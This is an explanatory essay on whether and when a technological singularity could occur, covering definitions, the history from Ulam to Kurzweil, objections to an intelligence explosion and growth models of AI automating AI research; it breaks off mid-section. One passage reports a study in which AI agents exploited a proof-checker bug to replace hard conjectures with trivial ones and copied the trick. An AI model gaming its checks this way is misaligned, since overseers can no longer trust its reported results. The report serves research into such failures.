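# Is the Technological Singularity a Question of When or of Whether? What Divides AI Forecasters, and the Evidence on Each Side

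## What forecasters are disagreeing about

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines drive progress so fast that past experience no longer helps predict what comes next. In most versions, people build a machine that can design machines better than they can, that machine designs an even better one, and the cycle repeats faster and faster. At the end of 2026, some informed people expect this to begin within a year or two, others think it is decades away, and a few think it cannot happen.

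Forecasters whose dates are thirty years apart, such as 2028 and 2058, usually agree that the singularity is possible, and they may even agree on how it would come about. They may differ on how much work remains, or they may mean different events by "singularity" and would give the same date if asked about either one.

### Four questions in one

People who argue about "the singularity" often argue about four questions at once. The first, possibility, is whether machines can exceed human intelligence at all. The second, acceleration, is whether progress would then speed itself up, with each generation of AI producing the next one sooner. The third, start date, is when AI would reach the level at which that could begin. The fourth, spread, is how fast the world outside the laboratories would change, such as hospitals, building sites, courts and ordinary jobs.

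Two forecasters can give different dates for when AI will transform the economy because they disagree about when AI will take over AI research, how much progress will then accelerate, or how quickly the results will spread. The dates alone don't show which of these they disagree about. Suppose Rosa expects the transformation by 2032 and Tom expects it by 2060. They might differ only on the start date. Both think that progress will run away once AI takes over AI research and that the economy will follow three years later, but Rosa expects the takeover in 2029 and Tom expects it in 2057. Or they might agree on 2029 and on runaway progress, but Tom thinks firms and regulators will need three decades to absorb what the laboratories produce. Or they might agree on 2029 and on the three-year lag, but Tom expects each improvement to be harder to find than the last, so machines make progress at about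 the pace people did, and the abilities that would transform the economy arrive only in 2057.

The question of whether machines can exceed human intelligence is different, because the other questions depend on it. If Tom thinks they can't, he has no date to give, and he can agree with Rosa about 2029, a runaway and a three-year lag only hypothetically, supposing such machines were possible. Those views would be odd but consistent. It therefore makes little sense to treat "never" as a very late date and average it with other forecasters' dates.

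Real forecasters also bundle these questions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) breaks the fast view into three claims: AI systems will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly lead to machines far beyond the most capable humans, and those machines will remake the world very soon after they arrive. He points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. A critic can accept all three directions and reject all three speeds, and Williams thinks the strongest sceptical case disputes only the speeds.

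In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate differently, between "transformationalists", who expect AI to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They trace the split to beliefs about whether intelligence needs biology, what span of time a prediction should cover, and how technology progresses over the long run. On their account, the disagreement is mostly about philosophy and history, and only a little about the machines. That seems right for possibility, but less convincing for acceleration and the start date, where people also disagree over quantities that are measurable in principle, such as how much AI speeds up a researcher's work.

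### What the words mean

"Singularity" itself has at least three meanings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) separated them, with some irritation at people who mash them together.

One claim forecasters disagree about is accelerating change, the idea that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, regular enough for a forecaster to predict when a given invention will arrive.

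Another idea, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, is that once minds smarter than ours exist, we cannot foresee what they will do. He gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To predict its moves, you would have to play chess as well as it does.

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement makes the next one come faster. Yudkowsky compares this to nuclear fission, where a chain reaction grows only if each event triggers, on average, more than one further event. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, the process yields about ten in total and dies out. At 1.1, it keeps growing until it meets some physical limit. This sensitivity to small differences in the returns to each step is one reason why well-informed people can look at the same laboratories and expect such different outcomes.

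Yudkowsky's point is that the modest versions of these ideas support each other while the strong versions clash. Anyone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099 assumes that the curve will survive the arrival of superhuman minds, when an explosion would break it and a horizon would hide whatever came after. The three meanings also differ in what they offer a forecaster. A smooth curve gives a date. An explosion has a threshold, with no calendar attached, and a horizon only limits what anyone can say about the years beyond it. (Mathematicians use the word more strictly, for a quantity that grows past every finite bound.)

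Several other terms recur in the debate. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, though writers differ on how much human involvement the term allows. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of it. Those two terms describe what a system can do, whereas transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy or society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. If adoption is slow, a company could have AGI for years before AI had effects that large.

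A timeline is a forecast of when a defined milestone will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution. Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and how fast it happens is a separate question from when it starts. One forecaster can expect AGI in 2030 and superintelligence several decades later, while another expects AGI in 2070 and superintelligence later that year.

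Forecasters can expect the same machines and still give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. Fisher and Severini, for example, use the term for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks". That phrase doesn't specify how wide the range must be. A forecaster who thinks AGI must do most of an office worker's job will name a later year than one who thinks a dozen school subjects are enough.

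### From Ulam to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) about his friend, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how ever faster technological change seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave the conversation only one sentence in a long article. He did not date it, mention superhuman machines, or make clear which of the two men had the thought. Later writers, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) in *The Singularity Is Near*, have attributed the words to von Neumann more firmly.

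The idea of technological acceleration is older than the word "singularity". Fisher and Severini point to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of technological acceleration. He later predicted that the curve would turn into a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest, which is the earliest missed forecast in this history.

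*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), turned a remark about fast change into an argument about machines. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good did not use the word singularity, but nearly every later version of the idea rests on this argument, and the philosopher David Chalmers has since set it out premise by premise.

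Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, in a passage that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). No one did, which counts against Good's timing but not his argument, because no step of the argument depends on a date. But the argument doesn't establish that progress would accelerate. If a machine can design a better machine, at least one improvement is possible, but Good's explosion also needs later improvements to keep coming quickly. He treated it as beyond doubt that they would.

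Vinge argued that the singularity was possible and also predicted when it would come. He recalled in a later talk (Vinge, 2005) that he had first made the case in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the 1993 paper he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that window remain. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop had accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years.

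Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he noted that von Neumann seemed to have had only ordinary progress in mind. He thought it could come through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Fisher and Severini class him as a "strong" transformationalist, someone who treats the outcome as inevitable, and contrast him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treats it as likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Some of Vinge's sentences fit the "strong" label, but he also wrote that the singularity might not happen at all, and he cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against thinking machines. In the failure he described, single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, so the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor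 of ten billion, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it. He thought the singularity was inevitable only if it was possible, in which case competition between states and companies would bring it about, whatever laws anyone passed.

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted Good's conclusion, but its staff wrote that they did not know when the explosion would occur. They suspected that AI was chiefly a software problem that would require new insight rather than faster chips. If they are right, there is no reason to expect that hardware trends can be used to predict the year.

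Kurzweil, by contrast, focuses on dates, which he derived from the rate of technical progress. He holds that this rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell them from people in conversation, and he expected the Singularity in 2045.

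Kurzweil's later date, 2045, combines a projection of what computing will cost with a personal judgement of how much computing is enough. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. With about 10¹² dollars a year spent on computing, the world would then add at least 10²⁶ computations per second each year, which is his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶, and a year's production would exceed all human intelligence a billionfold. He puts the Singularity at that point because he thinks the level of the early 2030s is not profound enough. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why a billionfold should be the threshold, or why matching the whole of humanity every year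 would not be disruptive. Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain, but AI Impacts notes that he never put that progress in years, so the reconstruction leaves open whether the software would be ready in time.

Kurzweil's book includes the loop Good described, in which machines redesign themselves in an ever faster cycle, but in this reconstruction his date does not depend on it. He also wrote that growth rates would stay finite, however steep they looked to people living through them. He kept the 2045 date in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

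Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates for the Singularity, 2030 and 2045, differ mainly because the two disagree about how fast take-off will be. They nearly agree on when intelligent machines will arrive, since Vinge's window closes one year after Kurzweil's date for the Turing test. Vinge thought the human era would be over a month or two after that arrival, or perhaps a day or two. Kurzweil expected the Singularity sixteen years after a machine could pass for a person.

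### Where people stand now

The word "singularity" is still ambiguous. In August 2026 Axios reported, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Axios defined the term as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and added that people still chose the research goals and checked the results. By that definition, the singularity can begin nineteen years before Kurzweil's date without either him or Altman being wrong about the facts. Axios also said that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work and governments have to learn what they are dealing with.

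Most people in the debate hold one of four positions. Some expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and an intelligence explosion to follow. Others also expect very capable AI soon, but think its further improvement, or its effect on the world, will be gradual. A third group thinks AGI is decades away. A few hold that machines will never exceed human intelligence, or that no explosion would follow if they did.

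## Arguments that superintelligence or an intelligence explosion cannot happen

Anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion can't happen has to reject some step in the argument that it will. Good gave that argument in three sentences, so its steps are hard to see. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stated them separately so that a critic can say which one fails.

### Good's argument in premises

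Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone who expects human-level machines in 2150 and superintelligence in 2190 can accept his argument. Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

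He gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain consists of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. For the second premise, he argues that people usually improve a technology once it works. He notes an exception if the first human-level machine is a simulated brain, because simulating it more accurately won't make it any cleverer, and somebody will have to find another method.

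The third premise is Good's own step. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. Good took something like this pattern for granted. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the machines keep improving forever and never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer.

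Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most promising place to attack, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article in a special journal issue concentrated on it. In defence of the thesis, he suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. He adds that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

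The argument for an intelligence explosion also works without a single quantity called intelligence. Suppose better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming. Programming skill could then explode, along with any ability that rises with it. It is an open question which abilities those are. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

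### Could a machine match a human at all?

The oldest attack on the first premise comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this result shows human minds are not computers. A computer follows formal rules, so there is a true statement that it can't prove, but according to Lucas, a human mathematician can examine the rules and see that the statement is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no computation can reproduce.

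But the mathematician can see that the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. Nobody knows that for rules as complicated as the ones a brain would have to follow, and people contradict themselves often enough to make it doubtful.

Chalmers replies that even if the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build a device that relies on them too. Penrose himself thinks the brain is a physical mechanism. The same reply works against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objection that the brain doesn't work by applying rules to symbols, because engineers could in principle build a machine that doesn't either. So if Penrose is right, people will have to wait for new physics, but they may still build artificial minds eventually.

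Gödel's theorem would also limit superintelligent machines, but we can infer little from it about what they could do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists it among the limits on any superintelligence, along with the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. The paper adds that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a machine could, for example, cure ageing. A machine that cannot prove some true statements of arithmetic might still be far better than people at designing chips.

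The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raised a different worry, that a machine could behave exactly as we do and still understand nothing. That may be true, but it doesn't affect the forecast. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer will ever have human intelligence, because a computer can only run what someone can put into mathematics. They describe the human brain and body as a complex system that keeps changing, responds to its surroundings, and never settles into a stable statistical pattern. Mathematicians can't model systems of this kind as accurately as they can model the orbits of planets.

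This shows at most that nobody can build an exact working model of a human being, and it's not clear why anyone would need one. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular afternoon next spring, but it can simulate realistic spring weather. A machine could likewise be as good as a human lawyer without being able to predict that lawyer's next sentence. Landgrebe and Smith also devoted a chapter to arguing that machines will not master human language. A few months after the book came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could converse on almost any subject. They can reply that fluency is not mastery, and perhaps it isn't. But engineers achieved that fluency without the kind of mathematical model of conversation that the argument implies they would have needed.

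In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect machine-learning methods and as much data about human behaviour as she likes. She must find a program, below some maximum length, that responds to situations in a human-like way noticeably more often than chance. The paper proves that no efficient method can do this reliably. As the situations become richer, the search soon takes too long for any computer that people could build.

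The proof has these premises:

- Human-like intelligence is a matter of producing suitable behaviour in each situation.
- The engineer has to find her program by learning from samples of that behaviour.
- No fast method, even one that uses random choices, can solve a large family of hard problems that computer scientists call NP. Nearly all of them believe this, though nobody has proved it.
- The samples could follow any pattern at all, so her method has to cope with every possible pattern.

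In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) disputes the last premise. He argues that human behaviour is a particular, highly structured pattern, and that van Rooij and colleagues give no reason to think it is among the hard ones. A problem can be intractable in general even if particular cases are easy. Guerzhoy thinks the gap is hard to repair because someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove things about it, and also account for the built-in tendency of actual learning systems to find some patterns much more easily than others.

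The theorem may well be correct, but it's about learning in general. Even without Guerzhoy's objection, it would leave two gaps in the argument against superintelligence. First, van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking may be a kind of computation, so a suitable program could exist, and people could find it some way other than learning from data. Second, a superintelligence wouldn't have to be human-like, just as the best chess programs don't play like people.

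### Machines without an explosion

Other critics accept that machines may match human intelligence but deny that an intelligence explosion would follow. One is the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always fitted to a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, for example, might not survive more than a few days. He also argues that most of what makes a person capable lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. If so, a better brain alone would add little, and designing one would take a whole civilisation rather than a single brain. Civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, and Chollet thinks its progress looks steady, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

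Yudkowsky replied the same year that brains matter more than this suggests. Humans went to the Moon with much the same brains that evolved on the savannah, while a chimpanzee raised among books and tools doesn't learn physics. I doubt the octopus example outweighs that.

Chollet's point also applies mainly to a machine working alone, and Genewein and colleagues stress that digital minds don't have to work alone. Operators can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, run millions of copies, and let them share experience far faster than people can. A data centre full of human-level AI researchers would be more like a research field than a single clever brain. Someone who agrees with Chollet that general intelligence doesn't exist can also still worry about the version of the argument in which programming skill explodes. The remaining part of his case is the claim that self-improving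 systems, including civilisation, tend to meet growing resistance.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Many things grow explosively for a while and then stop. For example, a well-known model from 1960 implied that continued growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. As of late 2026, the population is about eight billion.

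He expects AI progress to slow down for several reasons. Good ideas get harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first. He compares research to fishing in a pond where only the clever fish remain, so even a better angler would still face that difficulty. The slowest part of a process also limits progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole gets at most ten times faster. Hardware has physical and financial limits too: chips overheat, factories cost billions, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

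Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings proportionately more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in playing strength. The comparison with games is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by about ten. Chalmers had already warned that the success of the argument for an intelligence explosion can depend on how intelligence is measured, and that the measure must match our ordinary sense of "far more intelligent".

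Thorstad seems to be right about the Turing example. It is a single data point from the beginning of computing, before anyone had found the easy ideas. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many people more intelligent than Turing never designed a computer. So the proportionality thesis has very little direct support.

That leaves it unproven rather than false, and there are good replies to each of the reasons for expecting a slowdown. One reason is that research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. But if AI could do the research, and the computing power available for it grew tenfold a year (counting gains in efficiency), as they estimate, the same increase would take little more than a year.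 They concede that this covers only the thinking, since the AI researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

Bottlenecks limit how large a speed-up can be, but the limit may be high. Even if AI research could go at most ten times faster than it does now, it could still make a decade of progress in a year, which for many purposes would be an intelligence explosion.

Physical limits on intelligence would prevent a large jump beyond the human level only if they were close to that level. The speed of light limits every vehicle, yet people still moved from horses to jet aircraft. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper bound on intelligence. Genewein and colleagues likewise think it unlikely that machines would level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of machines.

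Thorstad claims less than his title suggests. He says his arguments don't show that the singularity is physically impossible, and that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He concludes that nobody should be confident in a long period of runaway growth without much better evidence. He also sets a high bar for an intelligence explosion, noting that people often use the term for growth faster than a doubling every two years. That rate would still increase intelligence a thousandfold in twenty years, so the distinction might not matter to people living through it.

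Much of the disagreement over infinity is likewise about wording. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the futurist Dvorsky debates the science-fiction writer Naam. Naam accepts that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, but objects that being twice as smart as a human doesn't let a machine make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky answers that nobody claims it does, only that machines could go from a low level to a very high one in a short time.

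Naam's better objection to the short timescale is that, on many interesting problems, exponentially more computing power yields roughly linear progress. This is true of exact solutions, but exact solutions are often unnecessary. As Genewein and colleagues point out, no computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, yet programs play extremely strong chess with a tiny fraction of the computation that perfect play would require. It is unknown whether designing better AI allows similar shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems the only way to learn how good a shortcut can be is to find it and try it.

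### Whether present methods are enough

The best-known sceptics make a narrower claim, that current methods are not enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn mostly from text, which captures little of the world, whereas a small child has already taken in a vast amount of information through its eyes and knows that an unsupported cup will fall. LeCun thinks machines need an internal model of the world to predict the consequences of their actions and plan, and *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out his design for one that could. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with systems that handle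 symbols and explicit rules.

Neither LeCun nor Marcus thinks that human-level machines are impossible. They think most of the industry is taking the wrong approach. If they're right, human-level AI will be delayed until someone finds a better one, which could take five years or fifty. Good's argument would still apply after that. LeCun and Marcus therefore shouldn't be grouped with Landgrebe and Smith, even though all four say that today's AI companies will fail at what they are attempting.

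"Present methods" are also getting harder to define. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that training a large network on human data, fine-tuning it and letting it reason for longer won't produce human-level AGI without further ingredients. Developers are already adding some, including memory, learning from experience, and practice at making decisions. If a future system combines a language model with a model of the world, LeCun and his opponents may both say they were right. Progress has also continued so far. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements that include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

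Genewein and colleagues treat the possible failure of neural networks as one of seven frictions that could slow or stop the passage from AGI to superintelligence. They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Two of the other frictions are shortages. Developers may run out of good training data, or their need for money, chips and energy may grow faster than the world's supply. AI-generated data, more efficient methods, and income from selling AI could each ease these shortages. Another friction is that research gets harder, but Genewein and colleagues think this may be minor once AI can do research.

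The abstraction barrier, proposed by their co-author Alexander Lerchner, is closer to LeCun's complaint. Today's systems learn from concepts that people have already worked out, and they may be unable to form new ones. A modern model trained on just as much text as now, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it, seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If new concepts have to come from contact with the physical world, AI might improve only as fast as experiments allow. Even so, very large groups of human-level systems might outperform any human organisation.

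Self-improvement also faces an evaluation problem. A self-improving system needs some way to tell which changes are improvements, and people can't easily check its work once it is better than they are. The paper describes a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some protested to their peers and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improvement loop that rewarded such proofs would make the agents better at cheating without making them better at mathematics. This objection deserves more attention than it usually gets, because faster computers also speed up the cheating.

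Finally, people might choose to slow down. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent it. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent one, since a foreign power might then get there first. Fisher and Severini think the singularity argument should include such competition as a third force, alongside rising speed and rising intelligence. Genewein and colleagues also expect rivalry between states to weaken any slowdown, though they think serious accidents could change what the public will accept.

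They don't estimate how much any of the seven frictions matters, and call each an open research question. Most of them work for a company that is trying to build AGI, so their optimism deserves some caution. But they claim only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out".

### What each objection would rule out

An objection can be sound and still refute only a small part of the forecast. Just two of the objections below would justify concluding that human-level machines will never exist, and both have the gaps described above.

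| Objection | Effect if sound | What would still be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas, from Gödel's theorem | Rules out a machine equivalent to a human mind | Machines that outperform people at most tasks |
| Penrose, from Gödel's theorem and physics | Delays it until engineers can use the right physics | Human-level machines of a new kind, and an explosion |
| Landgrebe and Smith, from complex systems | Rules out human-level AI on computers, and so the explosion | Useful narrow tools |
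| Van Rooij and colleagues, from intractability | Rules out one route, learning from data, and so delays it | Machines that people build in another way |
| Chollet, from situated intelligence | Rules out a runaway by a single machine, and slows the rest | Steady progress by people and machines together |
| Thorstad, from diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits | Slows it, and makes a long runaway unlikely | Human-level machines and a shorter jump beyond them |
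| Naam, from hard computing problems | Slows it | Smarter-than-human machines |
| LeCun and Marcus, against present methods | Delays it | An explosion by another method |
| Shortages of data, money, chips or energy | Slows or delays it | An explosion once methods become efficient enough |
| Abstraction barrier | Slows it to the pace of experiments | Superhuman groups of human-level AIs |
| Evaluation problem | Slows or stalls it | Fast progress wherever results are easy to check |
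| Deliberate slowdown | Delays it for as long as the restraint lasts | An explosion afterwards |

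## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Good and Thorstad disagree mainly about whether AI's growing ability to find improvements outweighs the growing difficulty of finding them. A feedback loop doesn't guarantee an explosion. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips run the tools engineers use to design the next chips, yet chip design hasn't exploded. Economists have equations for weighing the two effects, and several researchers have applied them to AI.

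### The growth equation

The usual starting point is a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let L be research effort, such as the number of researchers. Then:

growth rate of S = k × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers who work at the same time speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software efficiency doubles, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 19% if β is 0.3 and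 by about 46% if β is 0.9.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate therefore sinks towards zero. To keep it constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as S^β, which means that S rises in proportion to L^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at that rate too.)

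Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run on those chips, so L rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L gives:

growth rate of S = k′ × S^(λ−β)

where k′ is another constant. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and growth slows down.

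Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.3, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. Then r is 2, and each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last, so the next two take 0.81 and 0.66 years. Software becomes a thousand times as efficient after about 4.7 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 5.3 years, which makes this a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

If β is 0.9 instead, r is two-thirds and each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. Efficiency still grows without limit, but a thousandfold gain takes about thirty years. The value of r therefore determines whether the model produces an explosion. The two paths would be hard to distinguish early on, since after two years software would be about 4.8 times as efficient with the lower β and 3.5 times as efficient with the higher one.

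Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the same point with identical AI researchers who write papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

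Software progress can still be fast if r is below 1, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Suppose AI takes over research when software efficiency is doubling every month, and r is 0.7. After the first one-month doubling, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total gain of roughly thirtyfold in under a year. (Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work here, so λ is 1.) They think this might be similar to the present yearly gain from better software, better chips and more spending combined, and it would come when AI could already do all AI research.

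### When AI can do only part of the research

The derivation above assumes that AI takes over every research task at once. In practice, AI will be able to do some tasks long before others. Davidson's 2023 model of take-off already allowed for this, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a related problem with how the growth equation counts researchers. If research effort is a single quantity, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

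Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient.

Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion, because the tasks that only people can do would hold back the rest. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the tasks in unlimited quantities. If no task can make up for a shortage of another, research speeds up at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times. In both cases, progress eventually slows unless the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking.

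Capability alone isn't enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips are spread across more work, and the total supply of research labour stays the same. For an explosion, capability and efficiency must each outpace the growing difficulty of research. In Tadepalli's equations, people always keep some of the tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough.

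To estimate how fast that share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The assumption is a strong one, because AI may be able to do a long but routine task and still lack the judgement that some short tasks need.

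Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges that span the published evidence, and an explosion followed in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, and that the historical data are too noisy to support a precise one. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving also accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. But the model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, so shortages of compute for experiments or for training new models could prevent an explosion even where both conditions hold.

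### When experiments need scarce compute

If a million AI researchers shared the chips that once served a thousand people, they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), which measures how far extra researchers can replace compute. It is the percentage by which a company minimizing its costs would change its ratio of researchers to compute if their relative price changed by 1%.

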